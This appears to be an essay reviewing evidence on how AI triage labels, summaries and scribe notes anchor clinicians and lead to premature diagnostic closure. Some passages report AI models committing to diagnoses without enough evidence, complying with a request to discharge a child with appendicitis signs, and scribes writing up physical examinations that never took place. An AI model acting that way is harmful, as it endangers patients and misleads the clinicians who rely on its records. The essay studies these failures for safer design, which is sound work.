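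All of the residents spent longer on the cases with a distraction, unlike Al Essa's students, who were told to hurry. The residents were apparently trying to resist the misleading detail, but the extra time did not stop it from misleading those who lacked the knowledge. If reviewers of AI output are like these residents, a minimum time for each approval would achieve little.

General experience doesn't reliably substitute for this specific knowledge. Welsh, Copp and Breyer tested 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, on scenarios that included someone else's earlier assessment. How much they anchored on that assessment did not vary significantly with their level of training. Specific knowledge can also be insufficient, as it was for the family physicians who decided that gardening wasn't exertion. Teaching them again that pain on exertion suggests heart disease would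 not have helped.

### Following an adviser who is usually right

On the knowledge account, an AI's label is more evidence, and a doctor should move towards it if the tool is accurate. Dhaliwal suspected in 2024 that AI would do very well on cases like those in the third experiment. If the tool is better than the doctor at telling a clot from heart failure, deferring to it is often sensible. Welsh and colleagues found that people relied more on an earlier assessment when it came from someone with more expertise, as a rational person would. A high weight of advice therefore does not by itself show automation bias, even when the advice was wrong.

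How much the doctor should revise the estimated probability of disease depends on the label's likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the disease who get the label divided by the share of patients with the alternative who get it. The tool's general accuracy can be a poor guide to this ratio.

In an illustrative group of 1,000 breathless patients with known heart failure, 900 are having a flare-up and 100 have a clot, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a flare-up. Suppose the AI labels 95% of the flare-ups "heart failure exacerbation" but also gives that label to 50% of the clots. The label's likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. The tool is right for 90.5% of the patients, only slightly better than the 90% it would achieve by giving everyone that label.

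For a patient with the label, the doctor should now calculate:

9:1 × 1.9:1 = 17.1:1

The tool has labelled 905 patients as having heart failure, and 855 of them do, so the label raises the chance of heart failure from 90% to 94.5%. A doctor who approves every one of these labels will be right about those 855 patients and miss clots in the other 50. The label is probably right, but that is a poor reason to skip the scan, because the patient still has a 5.5% chance of a clot, which can kill.

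To get this right, a reviewer needs to know the ratio for the two diseases in question, in patients like this one. A doctor who relies instead on the tool being "90% accurate" may give the label far more weight than it deserves.

### One label counted three times

Suppose the night doctor does know that the ratio is 1.9. The triage note, the AI's summary of the record and the handover all state that the woman has a heart failure exacerbation. He takes them for three separate opinions and multiplies by 1.9 for each:

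9:1 × 1.9:1 × 1.9:1 × 1.9:1 ≈ 61.7:1

| Times he counts the label | Odds for heart failure | Chance of heart failure | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9:1 | 90% | 10% |
| Once | 17.1:1 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Twice | 32.5:1 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| Three times | 61.7:1 | 98.4% | 1.6% |

The summary and the handover only repeated the triage label. They would have repeated it whether the woman had heart failure or a clot, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. The chance of a clot is still 5.5%, or about one in 18. The night doctor believes it is about one in 63, which means he is 98.4% sure of heart failure. He would be right to be that sure if a nurse, a second tool and a doctor had each examined her independently, with the same error rates, and diagnosed heart failure. If he orders a scan only when the chance of a clot is above 2%, she will not get one,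 because he counted the copies as evidence.

This is diagnostic momentum in the form of double counting. It can happen without anyone ignoring a finding, and each person's reasoning would be sound if the three statements were independent. The senior physician's approval the next morning can make things worse. If he approves the plan because the chart makes heart failure look 98% certain, the next reader may count his approval as another independent opinion.

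Knowing the distinguishing findings only partly helps. Suppose the night doctor finds that her calf is swollen and correctly judges that this is four times as common with a clot. If he had counted the label once, his estimate of the chance of a clot would rise to 19%. Because he counted it three times, it rises to only 6%. That is enough for a scan by his own rule, but he is still much more confident in heart failure than he should be, and a weaker clue might not have led him to order the scan.

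The reviewer lacks knowledge about the chart rather than about medicine. He needs to know that the three statements have a single source, and training on clots and heart failure wouldn't teach him that. Telling him to think harder wouldn't either, if the notes don't show where their wording came from.

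## The view that the AI itself commits too early

According to the third explanation, the early-commitment account, the best place to stop the error is the AI's first answer. The intake tool labelled the woman's case before anyone had looked at her legs. It could instead have asked whether one calf was swollen, or reported that it could not tell a flare-up from a clot. Every later reader would then have started with an open question, and the night doctor could not have counted a wrong label three times.

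Handler and colleagues hold that the companies that develop the models and the institutions that deploy them bear most of the duty to prevent such errors. An instruction to hold back when unsure made the models they tested safer, but they do not expect individual users to add one consistently. The instruction also left many errors in place, so they want developers to change how they train models and build systems around them. At least one developer shares the aim, as OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists recognising when more context is needed as a form of progress.

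### Choosing an answer when none is right

Handler and colleagues define premature closure in an LLM as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", meaning that the model gives an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask a question, decline, or send the patient for urgent care. They tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

For the first test, the researchers took 990 multiple-choice questions, some from American licensing exams and some from African medical schools, and deleted the correct option from half of them. The models could abstain, but on the questions with no correct option they still chose an answer 53% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often. When the researchers added a rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option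 was clearly correct, the average fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on the American questions, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models' accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one percentage point.

However, a missing answer option is a poor substitute for a missing finding. The exam question still describes the whole case, because its writer has already chosen the relevant results. A model can work out the diagnosis, notice that it isn't listed, and correctly reject the options, whereas the intake tool needed to gather more information. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other. The exam format also encourages guessing, since one option is always right on a real exam. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) used the same design with an explicit "insufficient information" option, and most models still picked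 one of the remaining answers. That result has the same weakness, because deleting an option removes no facts about the patient.

The open-ended tests are closer to clinical practice. Handler and colleagues gave the models 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and an average of 30% of the answers were inappropriate. The failures were concentrated in 181 questions that needed more context but contained no obvious sign of danger. The models answered these without asking anything 73% to 96% of the time. When the missing context came with signs of danger, they failed less often, not advising urgent care in 5% to 36% of cases. The woman's breathlessness would probably count as urgent, which is somewhat reassuring, but a tool can send her to the emergency department and still label her "heart failure exacerbation".

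On 191 further queries that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers, the failure rate was 78%. One query was an instruction to write discharge notes for a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Queries like this partly measure whether a model defers to someone else's opinion, which is a different fault from stopping early. The safety instruction lowered the failure rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, but every model still failed on more than half of these queries.

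The main open-ended figures are based on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which also had the lowest failure rate on the HealthBench questions. Verdicts from a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly matched, but it was also one of the tested models.

### When the evidence arrives in stages

A more direct test is to reveal a case piece by piece and record when the model answers. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way on 1,035 written cases, in a benchmark called MINT. In the question-first version, the model saw the diagnostic question and answer options at the start, was told to wait until it had enough information, and could revise its answer later. In the question-last version, it received the same pieces in the same order but saw the question only at the end.

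When the question came first, the models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases from the question and options alone, before receiving any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

The results for the 600 cases based on American licensing questions show what the early answers cost:

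| Accuracy (%) | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

Nearly a quarter of GPT-5-mini's first answers were wrong, but its final answers were almost as accurate as when it had the whole case from the start. It changed a wrong answer to the right one in 20% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. The other two commercial models also corrected wrong answers far more often than they did the reverse. Some small models did not, including Qwen2.5-3B, which lost more correct answers than it gained.

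For the commercial models, then, waiting to ask for a diagnosis mainly prevented wrong early answers and hardly improved the final one. An early mistake does no harm in an experiment, because the model can overwrite it. But in a hospital, the triage nurse has already read the mistake by then, and its wording is in the X-ray request.

Some findings prompt early answers more than others. Fang and colleagues took 249 cases containing laboratory results and moved the results to different points in a ten-turn sequence. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after seeing the results in 75% of cases when they came at the second turn, 14% when they came at the fifth, and 8% when they came at the tenth. Immediate answers were less harmful in diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, but led to substantially more errors in other diseases. An intake tool that reads the record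 first may process a striking blood result before asking the patient anything.

MINT does not specify when a model has seen enough evidence to make a diagnosis. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) marks that point in 1,050 cases drawn from published reports. Each case has ten candidate diagnoses and about 26 findings, which are revealed one at a time. Three LLMs marked the earliest finding at which the evidence singled out the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. People checked only some of these marks, so individual marks may be off by a few findings.

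All nine tested models often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but turning on their reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, sharply raised the rate of early answers, to between 94% and almost 100% in seven models. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73% to 37% with reasoning on. A model's written reasoning is only loosely comparable to a doctor's deliberation, but these results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes a model wait.

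Missing knowledge does not explain most of this. When a model had not yet answered by the time the evidence became sufficient, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Feng and colleagues then prevented the models from answering before that point. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points among the cases that had originally ended too early. This is the best evidence for the early-commitment account, because the researchers changed only the point at which the model could answer. But blocking early answers this way requires knowing when the evidence is sufficient, which nobody running an intake tool knows.

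The researchers also shuffled the findings that came before the sufficient point. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, although order should make no difference under Bayes' rule. The order affected whether and when the models answered. In the cases that reached the sufficient point, the models' probabilities there were similar across orderings.

In psychiatry, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) similarly found that diagnoses made once the information was sufficient were more accurate than premature ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 maintained their performance better than most models when the information came in stages. Prompts encouraging models to abstain helped only a little.

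### When the model has to ask for the evidence

In MINT and in Feng and colleagues' test, the model was given more evidence whether or not it asked, whereas a tool that interviews a patient gets only what it asks for. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) argues that the main difficulty for current models is finding and using the right evidence, more than having the medical knowledge.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to gather the patient's information themselves. It turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, and could then ask up to 50 questions or order tests. GPT-6 Luna got 83.9% of diagnoses at least partly right when it received the complete file, but only 47.4% when it had to gather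 the information. All seven models lost at least 24 percentage points. Some of the loss was expected, because the complete file can include test results that nearly reveal the diagnosis.

To find out whether the models were asking poor questions or reasoning poorly, the researchers took the consultations conducted by the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses and had the other models finish them. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose to 56.3% and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, so much of the problem was in the questions. Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were not shorter than the others, and GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, so requiring a minimum number of questions would not have helped a model that was asking the wrong ones.

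Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found that models requested less information as a case went on. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, from first visit to treatment planning. The models worked as agents, meaning they chose their own next step. The models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often leaving out the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that requested more information were more accurate overall.

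Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 66% were still wrong or incomplete in the last. This looks very different from the self-correction in MINT. One likely reason is that MINT supplied the correcting evidence, whereas these models had to request it. The last round also required a more exact diagnosis, so many of the persistent errors had the right disease but lacked its subtype. Results also varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors, Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B one of 14.

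A reviewer would have had trouble spotting these failures from the models' explanations. By a standard scoring scheme for clinical reasoning, 91% of the written reasoning that Braitsch and colleagues examined was high quality, although average accuracy was only 56%. The reasoning was often sensible given what the model had seen, but it could not account for a genetic test that nobody had requested.

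Newer models diagnose better but still often omit necessary steps. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations for which clinicians had specified the necessary questions and actions. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completed every required action, such as ordering a particular test, in only 44.1%. It met all the requirements in 29.4%, the best result of any model, followed by 28.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Some omissions may have been reasonable, and a missed referral is not premature closure. But when a tool is usually right without the needed tests, its users have little reason to notice the cases where those tests would have mattered.

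Having to ask for information can also make a model more accurate. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate when it could question the patient and order tests than when it had only an intake summary, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 34.5 points less accurate. The summary contained the patient's history but no test results, so a capable model could learn more by asking questions and ordering tests.

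### A second diagnosis lost after the first

Patients with several conditions, like the woman with the clot, are especially at risk of early closure because one correct diagnosis can seem to explain everything. A related error in radiology is satisfaction of search, in which a person finds one abnormality and stops looking for others.

In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simulated patients with one to four conditions. The models were Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, Gemini 3.8, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. None identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of the consultations. This standard is strict because a model also fails if it adds a condition the patient doesn't have, and the models often did that even when the patient had only one.

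The controlled experiments with GPT-5.6 are more informative. Each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the researchers ran every consultation twice, opening once with findings from each. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. Since the patient was the same both times, the opening must have caused the difference. GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases when both conditions shared the opening symptoms, compared with 37% when those symptoms belonged only to the first.

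When Kesmen and colleagues forced GPT-5.6 to keep asking questions after it would have stopped, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. It also did poorly when given the full record. On one of the two sets of patients, it identified the exact conditions 11% of the time, while a simple statistical model recovered 79% to 99% of them from the same records. Stopping early is therefore only part of the problem, and the model also seems to follow one idea at a time.

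### What this means for design

The simplest change is to ask for the diagnosis late. An intake tool could collect the history and pass it on without naming a cause, or withhold a diagnosis until certain findings are on file. The MINT results suggest that a good commercial model would lose little by waiting. Someone has to decide which findings to require. For a breathless patient, they might include the oxygen level and an examination of the legs. A clinic could write such a list more easily for common complaints than for rare ones.

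Designers can also let the model report that it lacks enough information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit option to abstain improved safe abstention far more than a larger model or advanced prompting did. Some models still guessed when they had the option, so it is not enough by itself.

The option to ask for more information can also make a tool too cautious if it cannot tell when it needs more. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models diagnose a case, ask for one more finding or hand it to a clinician. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 received the same 200 partial or complete descriptions of synthetic patients, and the three did not all choose the same action in 137 cases. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where the description was already complete. When it could only diagnose or abstain,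 Qwen diagnosed 105 cases correctly. With the extra choices, it no longer reached a correct diagnosis on its own in 43 of those cases, and its overall rate of wrong diagnoses did not fall significantly.

One alternative is to take that decision away from the LLM and give it to a fixed rule. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a controller that keeps a list of possible diagnoses, all equally likely at first, and removes those that the patient's answers contradict. It always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty the answer should remove. Suppose eight diagnoses remain. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, because three perfect halvings would leave one. A question that splits them four and four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer is. A question that separates one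 diagnosis from the other seven usually leaves seven:

Four against four: 3 − 2 = 1 bit

One against seven: 3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

The controller starts with the first question, stops after at most five, and gives a diagnosis only if exactly one is left. A rule like this is easy to inspect, but real findings, such as the swollen calf, seldom eliminate a disease. A real tool would also have to account for some diseases being much more common than others.

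Feng and colleagues tried a less rigid arrangement that separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. The model proposes a diagnosis, and a second call to the same model checks whether the findings favour it over the alternatives. Software then checks that the quoted findings are in the record. If a check fails, the model has to wait for more evidence. The system also retrieves notes, compiled from published cases, on which findings distinguish similar diseases. Early answers by Qwen3.8-27B fell from 50% to 15%, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.8 on its own rarely answered early but gave no answer in 60% of cases. With the new arrangement, that figure fell to 8% and its accuracy rose from 34% to 85%.

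Removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, more than the 3.5 to 9 points lost by removing the second check. This fits the knowledge account well, since the notes contain the same kind of distinguishing findings that Mamede and her colleagues taught to residents.

It is also a reason to keep the alternatives visible. All 32 models in Braitsch and colleagues' test did worse at weighing alternatives than at naming the diagnosis, so a tool probably needs to be designed to show them. For the woman, it could print "heart failure exacerbation or pulmonary embolism, legs not examined". That line would be harder to shorten to a settled diagnosis, and the emergency doctor would know to examine her legs next. No clinician saw such a line in these experiments, so its effect on the doctor is unknown. Some wrong labels would still reach him. Even with every safeguard in place, Feng and colleagues'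 five models answered too early in 11% to 20% of cases.

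## Whether the evidence against the first diagnosis is ever collected

When a wrong label reaches the emergency department, the doctor has already seen it when he chooses his questions and tests. Having read "heart failure exacerbation", he orders a chest X-ray and a BNP test, which measures a hormone that a strained heart releases. He has no particular reason to examine the woman's calves or order a D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots. The BNP comes back high, which often happens in people with long-standing heart failure but can also happen with a large clot. The next morning, the senior physician opens a chart in which every result fits heart failure. Even if he knows as much about clots as anyone in the hospital and reads every line with an open mind, he will probably approve the plan, because nobody collected the findings that would have made him doubt it.

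Any of the three explanations could account for this chart. Whichever is right, rereading the chart won't help, so someone has to go back to the patient.

A gap in the chart can also mislead a reviewer who takes it for a normal result. Suppose one swollen calf occurs in 40% of patients with a clot and 10% of patients with a flare-up. These figures are invented, but they keep the earlier ratio of four to one. A normal calf then occurs in 60% and 90%, so it favours heart failure by 1.5 to 1. If the odds of heart failure start at 8:1, the possibilities are:

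| The woman's calf | Odds for heart failure | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and normal | 8:1 × 1.5:1 = 12:1 | 8% |
| Not examined | 8:1 | 11% |
| Examined and swollen | 8:1 × 1:4 = 2:1 | 33% |

If a chart doesn't mention the patient's calf, a reviewer who assumes it was normal will put the chance of a clot at 8% when it is 11%. That error is small, but the reviewer also can't learn from the chart that an examination might have raised the figure to 33%, which matters more.

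### A triage note that mentions heart failure

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied almost exactly the woman's situation, but without AI. It analysed 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of 104 American Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with known heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases.

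The researchers counted a patient as tested for pulmonary embolism if the physician ordered a D-dimer test, either of two kinds of lung scan, or a leg ultrasound. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for factors including age, heart rate, oxygen level, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery and the severity of the heart failure.

| Adjusted result | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
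|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The 30-day figures include the embolisms diagnosed in the department, and they matter most to the argument. If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot, physicians would have been right to test fewer of them, and fewer would have turned out to have one. But the two rates were about the same. Dividing the diagnoses made in the department by those made within 30 days gives the share that physicians found at the first visit:

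Heart failure mentioned: 0.08 / 1.2 ≈ 7%

Not mentioned: 0.23 / 1.1 ≈ 21%

These percentages come from 2 of 43 embolisms and 231 of 1,081, so the lower one depends on two patients. At the higher rate, physicians would have found about nine of the 43. The drop in testing of about a third is therefore much more certain than the exact size of the drop in diagnoses.

The triage notes were not randomly assigned. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more hospital admissions for it in the previous year, and fewer of them had a fast heart rate (14% against 21%) or low oxygen (7% against 13%). Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but their data did not include some signs that could have influenced the physician, such as coughing up blood or swelling in both legs. They also could not rule out that the physician was following the patient rather than the note, since a patient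 who thinks "it's my heart failure again" may tell both the nurse and the physician. This makes little difference to a late reviewer, because the contrary evidence is missing either way.

The similar 30-day rates are not conclusive either. Given the confidence interval, patients with the label could have had a risk of embolism anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher than the others. Some of the later clots may have formed after the visit, and a clot that nobody tested for would not be counted.

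The label also accounts for only a small part of the delays. Physicians missed 41 embolisms at the first visit when the note mentioned heart failure and 850 when it did not. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis overall, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone. But the nurses named heart failure in only about one visit in 25, and an AI intake tool that printed a likely diagnosis for every patient would make such labels far more common.

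### Assigning the label at random

An experiment can remove most doubts about confounding. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), 156 medical students each assessed a mannequin with a simulated heart attack, while a physician spoke as the patient. The patient began by saying that his family doctor had sent him in and had called the problem an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, depending on the group. After that, he spoke only when asked a question. Everything else was the same for all groups.

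Of the students who heard no diagnosis, 92% recognised the heart attack, compared with 27% of those who heard "pulmonary embolism". When the researchers repeated these two conditions with 44 physicians, the figures were 95% and 65%.

Students with the wrong label did about as much as students with no label. Both groups asked a median of seven questions, although those with the wrong label had five minutes instead of four. They also took five measures, compared with 4.5. But they chose different measures. Only 8% requested troponin, a blood test for heart damage, compared with 27% of students with no label. Another test, D-dimer, was requested by 42%, and 17% examined the patient's legs, while nobody in the group without a label did either. The physicians' choices shifted in much the same way.

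The researchers also recorded who ordered a full electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart tracing that would probably have exposed the error. Of the 38 students with the wrong label who missed the heart attack, only 14 had ordered one. A reviewer of the other 24 cases would have had no tracing to read. Six of the eight physicians who missed the heart attack had ordered the ECG, so late review would have had a reasonable chance of catching those six errors.

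Some students knew that the character of the pain and where it spreads are typical clues to a heart attack, but they were no more likely to ask about them than students who didn't. This counts against the explanation that students fail to ask because they lack knowledge, at least the kind they can list on a questionnaire.

Some wrong diagnoses are easier to disprove than others. A student who suspects an embolism and orders a D-dimer may get a normal result, which counts against the embolism. A doctor who suspects heart failure and orders a BNP will probably get a high result in this patient, whether or not she has a clot. The simulation covered only one pair of diseases, so it can't show how common each situation is.

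The effect looks much weaker when the reader receives all the evidence at the start. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), medical interns read six fictional referral letters. Two contained only the main complaint, two also suggested the correct diagnosis, and two suggested a wrong one. The interns listed an average of 1.85 diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. But the suggestions made no significant difference to confidence, time or accuracy, which was 0.46 out of 1 with no suggestion and 0.51 with a wrong one.

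This is fair evidence that a suggestion need not distort how doctors read a complete case, although the main analysis included only 39 interns. The interns also listed their alternative diagnoses after diagnosing all six cases, so the lists may not match what they considered at the time. The experiment doesn't test whether a suggestion affects which evidence doctors collect, because the interns could not request more evidence, and Staal and colleagues say they did not study test ordering. In a real department, a doctor considering fewer diagnoses has fewer reasons to order a test.

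### Histories and triage labels written by AI

The labels in all three studies came from people. There is little direct evidence on AI labels, and no published trial appears to have randomly assigned them and then recorded which tests clinicians ordered.

The closest evidence on this question comes from a trial of 2,069 patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The chatbot took a history and wrote the specialist a report with one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report, and their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 without the chatbot. Of the 72 physicians who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. The physicians were evidently paying attention to the suggestions, and the shorter consultations left them less time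 to find anything that contradicted those suggestions.

The trial found no significant difference in test ordering, but it compared the number of tests, not the choice of tests. The same comparison would have missed most of the effect in Meyer and colleagues' simulation, where the wrong label changed the choice of tests but hardly changed the total. The trial's researchers also did not check whether the final diagnoses were correct. When they compared the specialists' notes with the chatbot's reports, the relevant part of the note was blank in roughly a quarter of cases or more. The reports also gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, partly to reduce anchoring, so a diagnosis presented without that evidence might have more influence.

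Other studies of AI at intake are even less informative on this point. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined 146 patients who were unexpectedly hospitalized within two weeks after an AI system took their histories and listed ten possible diagnoses. Diagnostic errors occurred in 11.0% of the cases and were not significantly associated with the accuracy of the AI's list. However, about 16 errors are too few to rule out a connection, and the study had no comparison group without the system. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026) reports shorter waits and fewer medical errors with AI triage than with two standard methods, but the study was observational, so it cannot show that the AI was responsible.

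### Examinations that never happened

Ambient scribes are AI tools that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes between findings that the AI left out of the draft and findings that were never in the recording. A reviewer can recover the first kind from the recording. If nobody examined or mentioned the woman's calves, the recording will contain nothing about them.

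A scribe can also fill the gap with something untrue. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, presenting what the patient had reported as the clinician's observations. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. If a scribe wrote "no calf swelling" when nobody had examined the woman's legs, the senior physician would raise the odds of heart failure from 8:1 to 12:1.

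Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is, and ranged from 28% to 97% when a sample of the notes was judged under different standards. The invented examinations are more troubling than the overall rate because, by any standard, a telephone call cannot include a physical examination.

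Omissions are also common. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Fox and colleagues' companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. They caught about the same share of factual errors, which is some evidence against the common claim that omissions are especially hard to spot.

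AI reviewers find omissions especially hard to detect. The companion paper tested eight designs in which a model compared a note with the transcript of the visit. Given a flawed note and a correct version of it, the models scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the two best methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. None of these methods can flag a question that nobody asked, because the answer is missing from both the note and the transcript.

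*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a more promising approach, in which the AI drafts the note, prompts the clinician for missing information and then updates the draft. The approach is meant to improve documentation. According to the paper, gaps in a transcript carry over into the diagnosis codes and the list of orders. The prompts could also help with diagnosis if they came early enough. If "Were the legs examined?" appeared on the screen while the woman was still in the department, the doctor could go back and examine them.

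### Summaries that leave out the alternatives

The choice of which notes to summarise can carry a framing into a record summary. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, gave GPT-4o the triage complaint and let it choose which of the patient's earlier notes to read. It used about half of them and wrote a one-sentence summary. It nearly always chose the heart tests for breathless patients and never did for patients with abdominal pain. This is sensible if the complaint is accurate, but if the triage nurse has already written "heart failure", the AI might skip an old note that mentions a clot.

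Emergency physicians rated the AI's summaries as more accurate than those written by the treating physicians, at 4.18 against 3.40 out of 5. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had excluded 12 of the 111 completed reviews because the complaint recorded at triage differed from the one in the treating physician's summary. This removed many of the cases in which a mistaken first framing could have misled the AI. In one of the remaining cases, both summaries said the patient had a clot in a vein of the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot at first, but the final scan did not appear to show it. Physicians also commented that the wording of the summaries would affect what they did. One wrote that a detail "colors our approach to this person's abdominal pain", and another said they would have seen a patient sooner. Golchini and colleagues did not measure whether such reactions changed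 any orders.

AI summaries of a hospital stay may also omit competing diagnoses. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which physicians used the AI's text in 57% of their final summaries. According to TechTarget, one of the three typical kinds of omission was a failure to fully convey diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses. Physicians rated 88% of the summaries they assessed as having no potential for harm, and the study concluded that reviewers could identify the omissions. But the next doctor to read the summary may not know which diagnoses were still open, unlike a doctor who has just treated the patient.

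Human notes leave things out too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote up those six cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the item missing from the AI draft, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. Making reviewers read more of the file may not help. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which physicians produced better case summaries and care plans when they had summarised and visualised information, but not when they only had access to more notes.

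Good evidence shows that a person's label can change which tests doctors order, and that AI notes and summaries can omit or invent findings. Little research has measured whether those AI documents also change which tests doctors order. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, a September 2026 paper, still lists the effects of such errors on safety and health among the questions that need research.

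### A trial that counts the tests

Researchers could answer much of this by randomising whether the doctor sees the AI's diagnosis. For each breathless patient with known heart failure, the emergency doctor would see the symptoms and history, either with or without the AI's most likely diagnosis. Some of the AI's diagnoses would be wrong in normal use, so the trial would not need to give real patients deliberately wrong ones, which Meyer and colleagues consider unethical.

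The trial should record which tests the doctors order, how many they order, and what they examine. If the effect were as large as in Ly and colleagues' study, about 730 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in embolism testing at the usual 5% significance level. That is close to the chatbot trial's size of about 690 per group. Detecting the difference in embolisms found at the first visit would take about 10,800 per group, so testing is the more practical main outcome.

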